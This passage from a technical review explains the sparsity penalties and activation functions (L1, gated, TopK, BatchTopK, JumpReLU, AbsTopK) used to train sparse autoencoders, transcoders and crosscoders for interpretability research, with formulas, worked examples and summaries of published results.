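# Sparsity penalties and activation functions in sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

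## What these dictionaries predict and what their training objectives share

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to describe that activity in units a person can interpret. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Each one has a large dictionary of these units, called latents or sometimes features, only a few of which are active on any given piece of text. Researchers keep most latents inactive mainly by adding a penalty on activity to the training objective or by choosing an activation function that sets most latents to zero. They developed nearly all methods of both kinds on sparse autoencoders and then applied them to transcoders and crosscoders, where some worked unchanged and others had to be modified.

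### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token alone. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in essentially this form:

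$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and everything those neurons pass on has to fit through the stream.

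A single number in these vectors rarely means anything by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) found one neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap and interfere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) notes that superposition therefore helps the network only if few features are active at once. If so, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list,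 and a method that looks for sparse sums may be able to recover the list.

Bricken and colleagues tried training the language model itself to have sparse neurons, but gave up because cross-entropy loss can favor neurons that respond to more than one feature. They illustrate this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, which is lower even though no superposition is involved. So they left the model unchanged and trained a separate dictionary on its activations, with squared error as the loss, which does not reward this ambiguity in the same way.

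### The common form

All the dictionaries in this family compute two things from an input vector $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, the latent's encoder vector. The dot product of this vector with the input, plus a bias, measures how strongly the latent's pattern is present. The activation function σ then zeroes most of these values, giving the latents' activations $f$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a latent's decoder vector, the direction the latent adds to the output. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the sum of the decoder vectors of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant.

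Training adjusts all of this to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error against a target $y$. The second is the sparsity penalty $S$, weighted by the coefficient λ. Both 2023 papers used an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the activations. Cunningham and colleagues also held every decoder vector at a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match. Other designs use a different penalty for $S$, or drop it and enforce sparsity through the activation function σ, as TopK does by keeping only the *k* largest latents on each token.

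The reconstruction and sparsity terms conflict, because activating more latents nearly always improves reconstruction. Researchers want interpretability, and the loss is a proxy for it that works only for dictionaries of limited size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, by storing a separate direction for each vector, but would explain nothing.

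These formulas do not require $y$ to equal $x$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders as the same encoder-decoder structure with different inputs and outputs.

### What each dictionary reads and what it predicts

In the table, *L* is the number of layers a dictionary covers, and ℓ is a layer's position among them, counting from 1.

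| Dictionary | What a latent reads | What the dictionary predicts | Decoder vectors per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | One activation vector, such as the residual stream at one layer | The same vector | 1 |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | That MLP's output | 1 |
| Skip transcoder | The input of one MLP | That MLP's output, with help from a linear map of the input | 1 (the linear map belongs to no latent) |
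| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The MLP input at its own layer ℓ | The MLP outputs of all *L* layers | *L* − ℓ + 1, for layer ℓ and every later one |
| Crosscoder over layers, acausal | The activations of all *L* layers | The same *L* activations | *L* |
| Crosscoder over layers, weakly causal | The activation at one layer ℓ | The activations of all *L* layers | *L* − ℓ + 1, for layer ℓ and every later one |
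| Crosscoder over models | The activations of every model on the same text | The same activations, model by model | 1 per model |

An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. It does not describe how the network computed it. Someone who wants to know how a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it has to go through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer changes from one input to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates some later latent on one sentence. That observation alone cannot settle whether English surnames would do the same. A transcoder replaces the MLP, and the direct effect of latent *i* on a latent *j* in a later layer, at the same token, becomes a product:

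$$\text{activation of } i \;\times\; (\text{decoder vector of } i \cdot \text{encoder vector of } j)$$

Only the activation depends on the text, so a researcher can compute the dot product for the two latents from the weights alone.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added the skip connection in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. It is a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that maps the input directly to the output. They argue from rank, the number of independent directions a linear map can carry. For any given pattern of active neurons, an MLP with ReLU units acts as a linear map of fairly high rank, but a few active latents can supply only a low-rank map. The skip matrix handles the linear part, and the latents handle the rest.

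Crosscoders start from a different problem, which is duplication. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a hypothetical model in which two features are present at some layer, the next few layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist in the stream. Separate autoencoders at each layer would list 13 latents for this, most of them copies. An ideal crosscoder would list three. To get there it gives each latent a single activation, which it computes from all the layers together, and a separate decoder vector for each layer:

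$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer ℓ, and the reconstruction error is a sum over layers. The same latent's decoder vectors can point in different directions at different layers, such as layers 5 and 12.

This version is acausal because a latent can use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one, which the model itself cannot do. In the weakly causal version, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. The terms "crosscoder" and "transcoder" overlap in use. Lindsey and colleagues treat the CLT as a strictly causal crosscoder, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) likewise presents causal crosscoders as a generalization of transcoders.

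The CLT joins the two ideas. It keeps the transcoder's target, MLP outputs, and lets a latent write to many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give its prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f^{\ell'}$$

where $f^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer ℓ′. Strip out every term except ℓ′ = ℓ and a set of per-layer transcoders remains. The extra terms are numerous. In the 36-layer model that Zhuo and colleagues studied, a latent at the first layer has 36 decoder vectors and a latent at the last has one, and the CLT needs 666 decoder matrices where per-layer transcoders need 36. It also fits the layers jointly, since a latent at layer 3 can take over work that a latent at layer 20 would otherwise do.

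A crosscoder over models uses the same formula with models in place of layers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained one on a base model and its chat-tuned version. Each latent has one activation and two decoder vectors, one for each model. A decoder vector close to zero suggests that the latent belongs only to the other model. The models need not be related or even have the same width. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers this way.

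### L0, FVU and dead latents

Three measurements recur throughout this work. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the target's mean. A dead latent is one that has not fired on any input over a stated period of training.

Suppose a dictionary with five latents runs on four tokens. Two latents are active on the first token, one on the second, three on the third and two on the fourth, so L0 is 8/4 = 2. For simplicity, the target is a single number, with values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on the four tokens, and the dictionary predicts 2, 3, 4 and 7. Its squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which total 2. Predicting the target's mean, 4, on every token would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20, so the FVU is 2/20, or 10%. If the fifth latent is inactive on all four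 tokens, it is dead over that window.

In practice, the windows for counting a latent as dead are far longer. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens without activity, and Zhuo and colleagues use 250 training steps, about 8.2 million tokens. A dictionary that always predicts the mean has an FVU of 100%. Paulo and colleagues start their skip transcoders at this point by setting the decoder and the skip matrix to zero and the output bias to the average MLP output.

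FVU and L0 are hard to compare across rows of the table. An autoencoder's FVU is a share of the variance of the activation it reads, while a transcoder's is a share of the variance of an MLP output, so an FVU of 10% means something different for each. L0 also means different things for different dictionaries. Zhuo and colleagues allow their CLT 360 active latents per token, an average of ten for each of its 36 layers. A crosscoder latent that writes to eight layers counts once, whereas eight autoencoders might each use a latent to represent the same thing. FVU also doesn't measure whether the missing part of the reconstruction matters to the model, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also reports how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

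### From autoencoders to the 2026 variants

Cunningham et al. published their autoencoders in September 2023, and Bricken et al. published theirs weeks later, in October. In June 2024, Dunefsky et al. gave the first thorough evaluation of transcoders, which other researchers had already suggested, and Gao et al. introduced TopK to autoencoders. Lindsey et al. introduced crosscoders in October 2024 and included preliminary experiments on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

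Skip transcoders followed in January 2025. In March, Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs to build a full method for tracing computations, and in April, Minder and colleagues revisited the two-model crosscoder. Later that year, McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders, transcoders with and without skip connections, and weakly causal crosscoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also released CLTs for the two smallest models.

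The 2026 work mostly varies these designs. In February, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model. In March, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapted crosscoders to models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced an open library for training CLTs. In April, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied CLTs to image models. In May, *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) tied a crosscoder's weights at different layers together and hid random layers from it during training. In November, Cross-Layer TopK set a single limit on the number of active latents across all the layers of a CLT, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) introduced transcoders that predict a model's hidden states from one layer to the next.

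The two-term loss has kept the same form throughout, which makes it easy to copy a recipe from one row of the table to another. But the same penalty can act on different things. In an autoencoder, an activation of 2 on a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction, so penalizing the activation penalizes that contribution. In a CLT, the same activation may multiply 36 decoder vectors of different lengths, which help predict several MLP outputs, some much harder to predict than others. Which parts of the objective still do what they did in an autoencoder when the target or the number of decoder vectors changes?

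## Choosing how latents are made sparse: L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU in autoencoders

The effect of a sparsity mechanism is easiest to see in an autoencoder, because each latent has only one decoder vector and the target is the input itself. Researchers have mainly used four mechanisms. The L1 penalty came first, in 2023, and TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK followed between June and December 2024. Each of the later three was meant to fix a fault in an earlier mechanism but had problems of its own.

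### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents, but gradient descent cannot lower it directly. A small change to a weight almost never switches a latent on or off, so the gradient of the count is zero nearly everywhere. The sum of the activations does respond to small changes, and it reaches zero only when every latent is off. That is why both 2023 papers penalized the sum instead. For the activation function σ they used the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

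$$\sigma(z) = \max(z,\, 0), \qquad S(f) = \sum_i f_i$$

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents, and they looked most closely at one with 4,096. One latent in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is only 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5, so many of its weak activations were false positives.

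Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They scored each latent by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict its activations from the description alone. Latents from a dictionary twice as wide as the stream scored higher on average than the stream's own axes, random directions, and the components found by PCA and ICA, two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth, with ICA doing about as well by layer 4 and the latents barely better than the alternatives in the last layer.

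Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty could learn interpretable latents, but their reconstructions were poor. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with one of these reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Part of the reason is shrinkage, which an example with a single latent can show.

Take a latent with a decoder vector of length 1, and let $x$ be the amount of its direction present in the input, so that the ideal activation is $x$. The latent's share of the loss is

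$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $-2(x - f) + \lambda = 0$, and so

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is 2.5. An activation of 3 would reconstruct the input perfectly but incur a penalty of 3, while 2.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total of 2.75. If $x$ is below 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, which the ReLU can't output, so the latent stays off.

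Now suppose that the penalty is a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its size. The best value for an active latent is then exactly $x$, which gives a total loss of λ. Switching the latent off gives a loss of $x^2$ from the error instead, so it should be active only if $x^2$ is greater than λ.

| Amount present, $x$ | Best activation with an L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Best activation with an L0 cost, λ = 1 |
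|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the L1 column, latents below λ/2 are set to zero, and all others are reduced by λ/2. Raising λ to remove weak false positives therefore also shrinks the strong, correct activations.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and looked for the effect in autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents per layer. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the inputs. They then tried to repair the trained autoencoders by giving each latent a scaling factor and retraining the decoder without a penalty. They had to leave the encoder frozen, because every variant that retrained part of it lost much of its sparsity. The repair lowered the squared error by 9% and reversed 24% of the increase in perplexity that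 the reconstructions had caused. The one-latent theory predicts that a latent's frequency should not matter, but among latents of similar strength, the more frequent ones needed more rescaling.

### Gated autoencoders: separating selection from size

An encoder with a ReLU does two jobs at once, since it decides which latents are active and how large they are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that the penalty is necessary only for selection, and gave each job its own calculation:

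$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \times \max(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x),\, 0)$$

Each latent's activation is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the latent's gate value is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second sets the activation's size. Both use the same encoder vector, but with different scales and biases, and the L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate value. Because the step from 0 to 1 passes no gradient back to the gate, training includes a second reconstruction that uses the gate values themselves. Each training step therefore takes up to 50% more compute, so the L1 autoencoders had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

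They compared gated and L1 autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Google's Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At many sites, the gated autoencoders matched the fidelity of the L1 autoencoders with half as many active latents. To measure shrinkage, they calculated the number γ by which to divide the reconstructions to minimize their squared error. A γ of 1 means no shrinkage. The gated autoencoders had a γ of about 1, while the L1 autoencoders had a γ below 1, which fell further as λ increased. γ is a better measure than Wright and Sharkey's length ratio, which overstates shrinkage because an imperfect reconstruction is on average shorter than its input even without shrinkage.

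One of their experiments also explains why Wright and Sharkey's repair recovered so little. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 autoencoder and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the gated autoencoder remained. Training with L1 had evidently also produced worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

### TopK

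Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. They adapted an activation function that Makhzani and Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

TopK keeps *k* latents on each token at their full values, and the loss no longer penalizes activation size, so there is no shrinkage. L0 equals *k*, whereas L1 requires training at several values of λ to find one that gives the desired L0.

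To check for shrinkage, they took trained autoencoders, fixed which latents were active on each token and optimized only the sizes of the activations. The sizes rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, while in TopK autoencoders they changed less and showed no overall tendency to rise or fall. The adjustment improved both kinds of autoencoder but closed only part of the gap between them, which agrees with the gated experiment.

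Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better at a given L0 than ReLU and about as well as gated autoencoders. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK's advantage was also larger in the language model's prediction loss than in squared error. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues also generated simple explanations for latents, in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. The explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They took this as evidence that TopK removes many of the spurious weak activations.

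Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, the share of the damage from zeroing the activations that the reconstruction avoids. The gated comparison used this older measure, which still ranks autoencoders correctly but can make a mediocre one look nearly perfect.

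A weakness of TopK is that every token has exactly *k* active latents, regardless of how much there is to describe. Gao and colleagues called this probably suboptimal and suggested limiting the average number instead. They also found that the dictionary overfits to the value of *k*. When they allowed more latents after training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose well above its original level. Training had always zeroed the latents ranked below *k*, so it had never corrected their sizes. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4*k* active latents, at one eighth of the weight, fixed this but made results at *k* itself slightly worse.

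The overfitting is also a problem when replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training, which lets the number of active latents vary. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold worked as well as TopK only if it gave an L0 below the training value. ReLU autoencoders did not have this problem. Training one with a weak L1 penalty, which shrinks activations less, and then setting its small activations to zero sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

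Large TopK dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents. Up to 90% of latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' runs without countermeasures, while 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent autoencoder, which was trained with them.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU cuts weak activations during training and gives each latent its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied it to language models with this activation function and loss, where $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, the value before the activation function:

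$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$$

They illustrate the reason with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its pattern is present, and low but often still above zero when it is absent. A ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder bias removes them, but also reduces the correct activations by the same amount. A threshold removes them without changing the correct activations, as in the L0 column of the table above.

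The JumpReLU penalty is L0 itself, which has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the thresholds with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an invented gradient at the jump. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and all the other weights train purely to reconstruct the input, as they do with TopK.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens for each autoencoder. They compared it with TopK and gated autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. At a given L0, JumpReLU always raised the language model's loss less than gated autoencoders did. It did at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. It also takes less compute to train than TopK, which has to sort the latents on every token, and in these runs it had few dead latents without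 an extra loss term to prevent them. In a blind rating of 405 latents, five people found the three kinds about equally interpretable. The researchers called the method a "mild improvement", which seems fair for results from one model.

Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and such latents tend to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 0.06% is about 79, and if each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, together they supply about eight of the active latents on an average token. With an L0 of 50, that would be about a sixth of the active latents. An L0 penalty discourages such latents less than an L1 penalty does, because it depends only on whether a latent is active, not on how large its activation is.

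JumpReLU also adds two settings, the starting threshold and the width of the region around the threshold where the substitute gradient applies. As with L1, λ controls L0 only indirectly, so a researcher who wants an L0 of 50 has to try different values of λ to get it.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept TopK's direct control of L0 but applied the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across the batch and zeroes the rest. Tokens have *k* active latents on average, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

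The table below compares the three activation functions on a batch of three tokens and four latents, A to D, with *k* = 2. The JumpReLU thresholds are 1.0 for A, 2.0 for B, 1.0 for C and 0.5 for D.

| Token | Pre-activations of A, B, C, D | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps | JumpReLU keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | A, B | A | A |
| 2 | 3.0, 1.6, 0.4, 0.7 | A, B | A, B | A, D |
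| 3 | 2.2, 2.5, 1.8, 0.9 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

TopK keeps B on the first token, at 0.3, and drops C on the third, at 1.8. BatchTopK drops that B and keeps that C because it keeps only the six largest values in the batch, the smallest of which is 1.4. JumpReLU compares each latent with its own threshold. It drops B at 1.6 on the second token and keeps D at 0.7, which would make sense if moderately high values of B are often spurious and D is reliable but never gets very large. It keeps seven activations, for an L0 of 2.33, and the thresholds would have to change to bring that to exactly 2.

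A plain ReLU would keep all twelve values. Lowering every encoder bias by 1.0 would leave the same six as BatchTopK but make each one 1.0 too small, so the 3.0 would become 2.0 and the 1.4 would become 0.4.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the methods on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384. They set *k* to 16, 32 or 64 and trained each autoencoder on 1 billion tokens. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models. The number of latents it activated ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, with a cluster of very low counts on the marker that begins each text, which carries almost no information.

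The comparison with JumpReLU was closer. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and raised the language model's loss less at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower squared error at every level, but raised the loss less only at *k* = 16. JumpReLU raised it less at 32 and 64, and the effect on loss is closer to what users care about. The JumpReLU autoencoders may not have been at their best, though, because they were trained on an eighth as many tokens as those in *Jumping Ahead*. Bussmann and colleagues did not test BatchTopK's interpretability, but expected it to be similar to TopK's.

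The main practical argument for BatchTopK is therefore convenience, since it reaches its target L0 during training with no λ to tune. *Jumping Ahead* had already described a version of the JumpReLU loss that penalizes the distance from a chosen L0, so Bussmann and colleagues go too far in describing it as impossible to give a JumpReLU autoencoder an explicit L0.

### The inference threshold of BatchTopK

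With BatchTopK, which latents are active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If the third token in the table were a copy of the first, the six largest values would include 0.7 and 0.4 from the second token. The second token would then have four active latents instead of two, even though its own values had not changed. This is tolerable in training, where batches are large and random, but not when a researcher wants to know which latents are active in a particular sentence.

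For use after training, Bussmann and colleagues replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold. They ran the autoencoder on a number of batches, noted the smallest positive activation that survived in each, and took the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{f_{ij}(X) : f_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $f_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent *j* on token *i* of batch *X*. If the smallest activation kept is 1.4 in one batch and 1.0 in the next, θ is their average, 1.2. From then on, the autoencoder works like a JumpReLU autoencoder with θ as the cutoff on every token.

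This threshold is a single value for the whole dictionary, whereas a JumpReLU autoencoder has a separate threshold for each latent. It matches the training rule, which also applies one cutoff to every latent in the batch. A latent like D in the table, with small but reliable activations, will therefore usually be off. Because θ is an average, L0 after training only approximates *k*. L0 will move further from *k* if the text differs from the training data, for example by producing generally larger activations, so it is worth measuring again with the threshold in place.

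Two 2026 papers still use a single global threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders and estimates the threshold from statistics gathered during training. *VFUSE*, which looks for latents linked to virulence in proteins such as toxins, learns the threshold and holds decoder vectors at length 1. A global threshold is easiest to justify when decoder vectors have equal length, because ranking latents by activation then ranks them by the size of their contributions.

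### What the activation functions have in common

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are all solutions to the same kind of problem. The link is the proximal operator, a standard tool in optimization. For a vector $u$ and a penalty $r$, it is

$$\text{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert^2 + r(v)$$

or the vector $v$ that makes the best compromise between staying close to $u$ and having a low penalty. The one-latent calculation earlier in this section was an example of it.

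The encoder of a sparse autoencoder can be derived from the proximal operator. Suppose the decoder is fixed and we want sparse activations that reconstruct $x$. If every latent starts at zero, one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error sets each latent to the dot product of its decoder vector with $x$, after the decoder bias is subtracted from $x$. The next step applies the proximal operator of the chosen penalty to these values. If training learns the encoder vectors and biases freely instead of copying them from the decoder, this is exactly a sparse autoencoder's encoder, with the proximal operator as its activation function.

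| Penalty, with negative activations forbidden | Resulting activation function |
|---|---|
| λ times the sum of the activations (L1) | ReLU after subtracting λ: $\max(u - \lambda,\, 0)$ |
| λ times the number of active latents (L0) | JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
| No cost for up to *k* active latents, more than *k* forbidden | TopK |

The cutoffs here, λ and $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, differ from the earlier λ/2 and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ only because this version halves the squared error. The lemma doesn't cover BatchTopK, but the same reasoning applies. If at most *n* × *k* latents can be active across a batch, the closest allowed set of activations keeps the *n* × *k* largest.

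On this view, choosing an activation function means choosing a penalty. JumpReLU corresponds to a penalty on L0 and TopK to a fixed limit on L0, which helps explain why they perform so similarly. The correspondence is looser for trained autoencoders. An ordinary ReLU subtracts nothing, so in an L1 autoencoder the learned weights and biases have to supply the subtraction that the L1 penalty implies. Trained JumpReLU thresholds differ between latents, while the lemma uses the same threshold for all of them. And one gradient step gives the exact answer only if the decoder vectors are orthogonal, which is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions.

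Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute many dead latents to that last difficulty. When decoder vectors are strongly correlated, a tiny change in the input can switch the exact L1 solution from one set of latents to another. A single-layer encoder cannot reproduce these jumps, and a latent that it fails to activate gets no gradient through the ReLU and stays off. They kept the L1 penalty but weighted it separately for each latent, so that it is smaller for latents that are often active and larger for those that rarely are. This removes most of the shrinkage. They also added a small penalty on squared activations, which makes the solution change more smoothly.

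They tested this on artificial data made from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. Every method worked reasonably well when the directions were uncorrelated. When they were strongly correlated, over 95% of TopK's latents died at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% for their method. But they ran every method without auxiliary losses or resampling, and Gao and colleagues considered an auxiliary loss essential to TopK. The experiment therefore shows how fragile TopK is without an auxiliary loss, but not which method would do best with one. On Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, their method also reduced dead latents and reconstructed competitively, so a modified form of L1 is still a viable choice.

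### The objection to non-negative latents

Every row of the proximal table requires non-negative activations. Zhu and colleagues object that many concepts have two directions. If one direction along an axis in the residual stream means "male" and the opposite direction means "female", a single latent that could go negative would cover both. A non-negative dictionary has to use two latents with opposite decoder vectors, or leave out one side. If it uses two, a researcher might not notice that they represent opposite ends of the same axis.

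Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If *k* = 1 and the pre-activations are −3, 1 and 0.5, TopK keeps the 1 and AbsTopK keeps the −3. In sentence pairs that differed only in using "man" or "woman", they found a latent that was positive for one word and negative for the other.

In tests on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. The study also used latents to steer the models toward refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, steering raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK.

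These margins are small, and two features of the comparison favor AbsTopK. First, Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand, which gives up the main advantage of learning a threshold for each latent. Second, a signed latent can replace two non-negative ones, so a TopK dictionary with twice as many latents, arranged in opposite pairs, could produce every reconstruction that AbsTopK can with the same number active. Some of the improvement in reconstruction may therefore come from the larger effective dictionary, whether or not the model's concepts have two directions. Researchers also need separate evidence about the negative side of a signed latent before they can call it the opposite of the positive side.

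## Training thresholds, reaching a target sparsity and keeping latents alive

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train JumpReLU's thresholds, and λ controls L0 only indirectly. In both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, latents that stop firing may never start again. Researchers developed remedies for these problems on autoencoders and later reused them for transcoders and crosscoders, often with the same settings.

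### Why a threshold has no gradient

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.8 and a pre-activation of 2.5 on some token, so it outputs 2.5. Raising the threshold to 0.81 doesn't change the loss, since the output is still 2.5 and the latent still adds one to L0. The loss changes only when the threshold passes 2.5, where it jumps. On any single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent would leave the threshold where it started.

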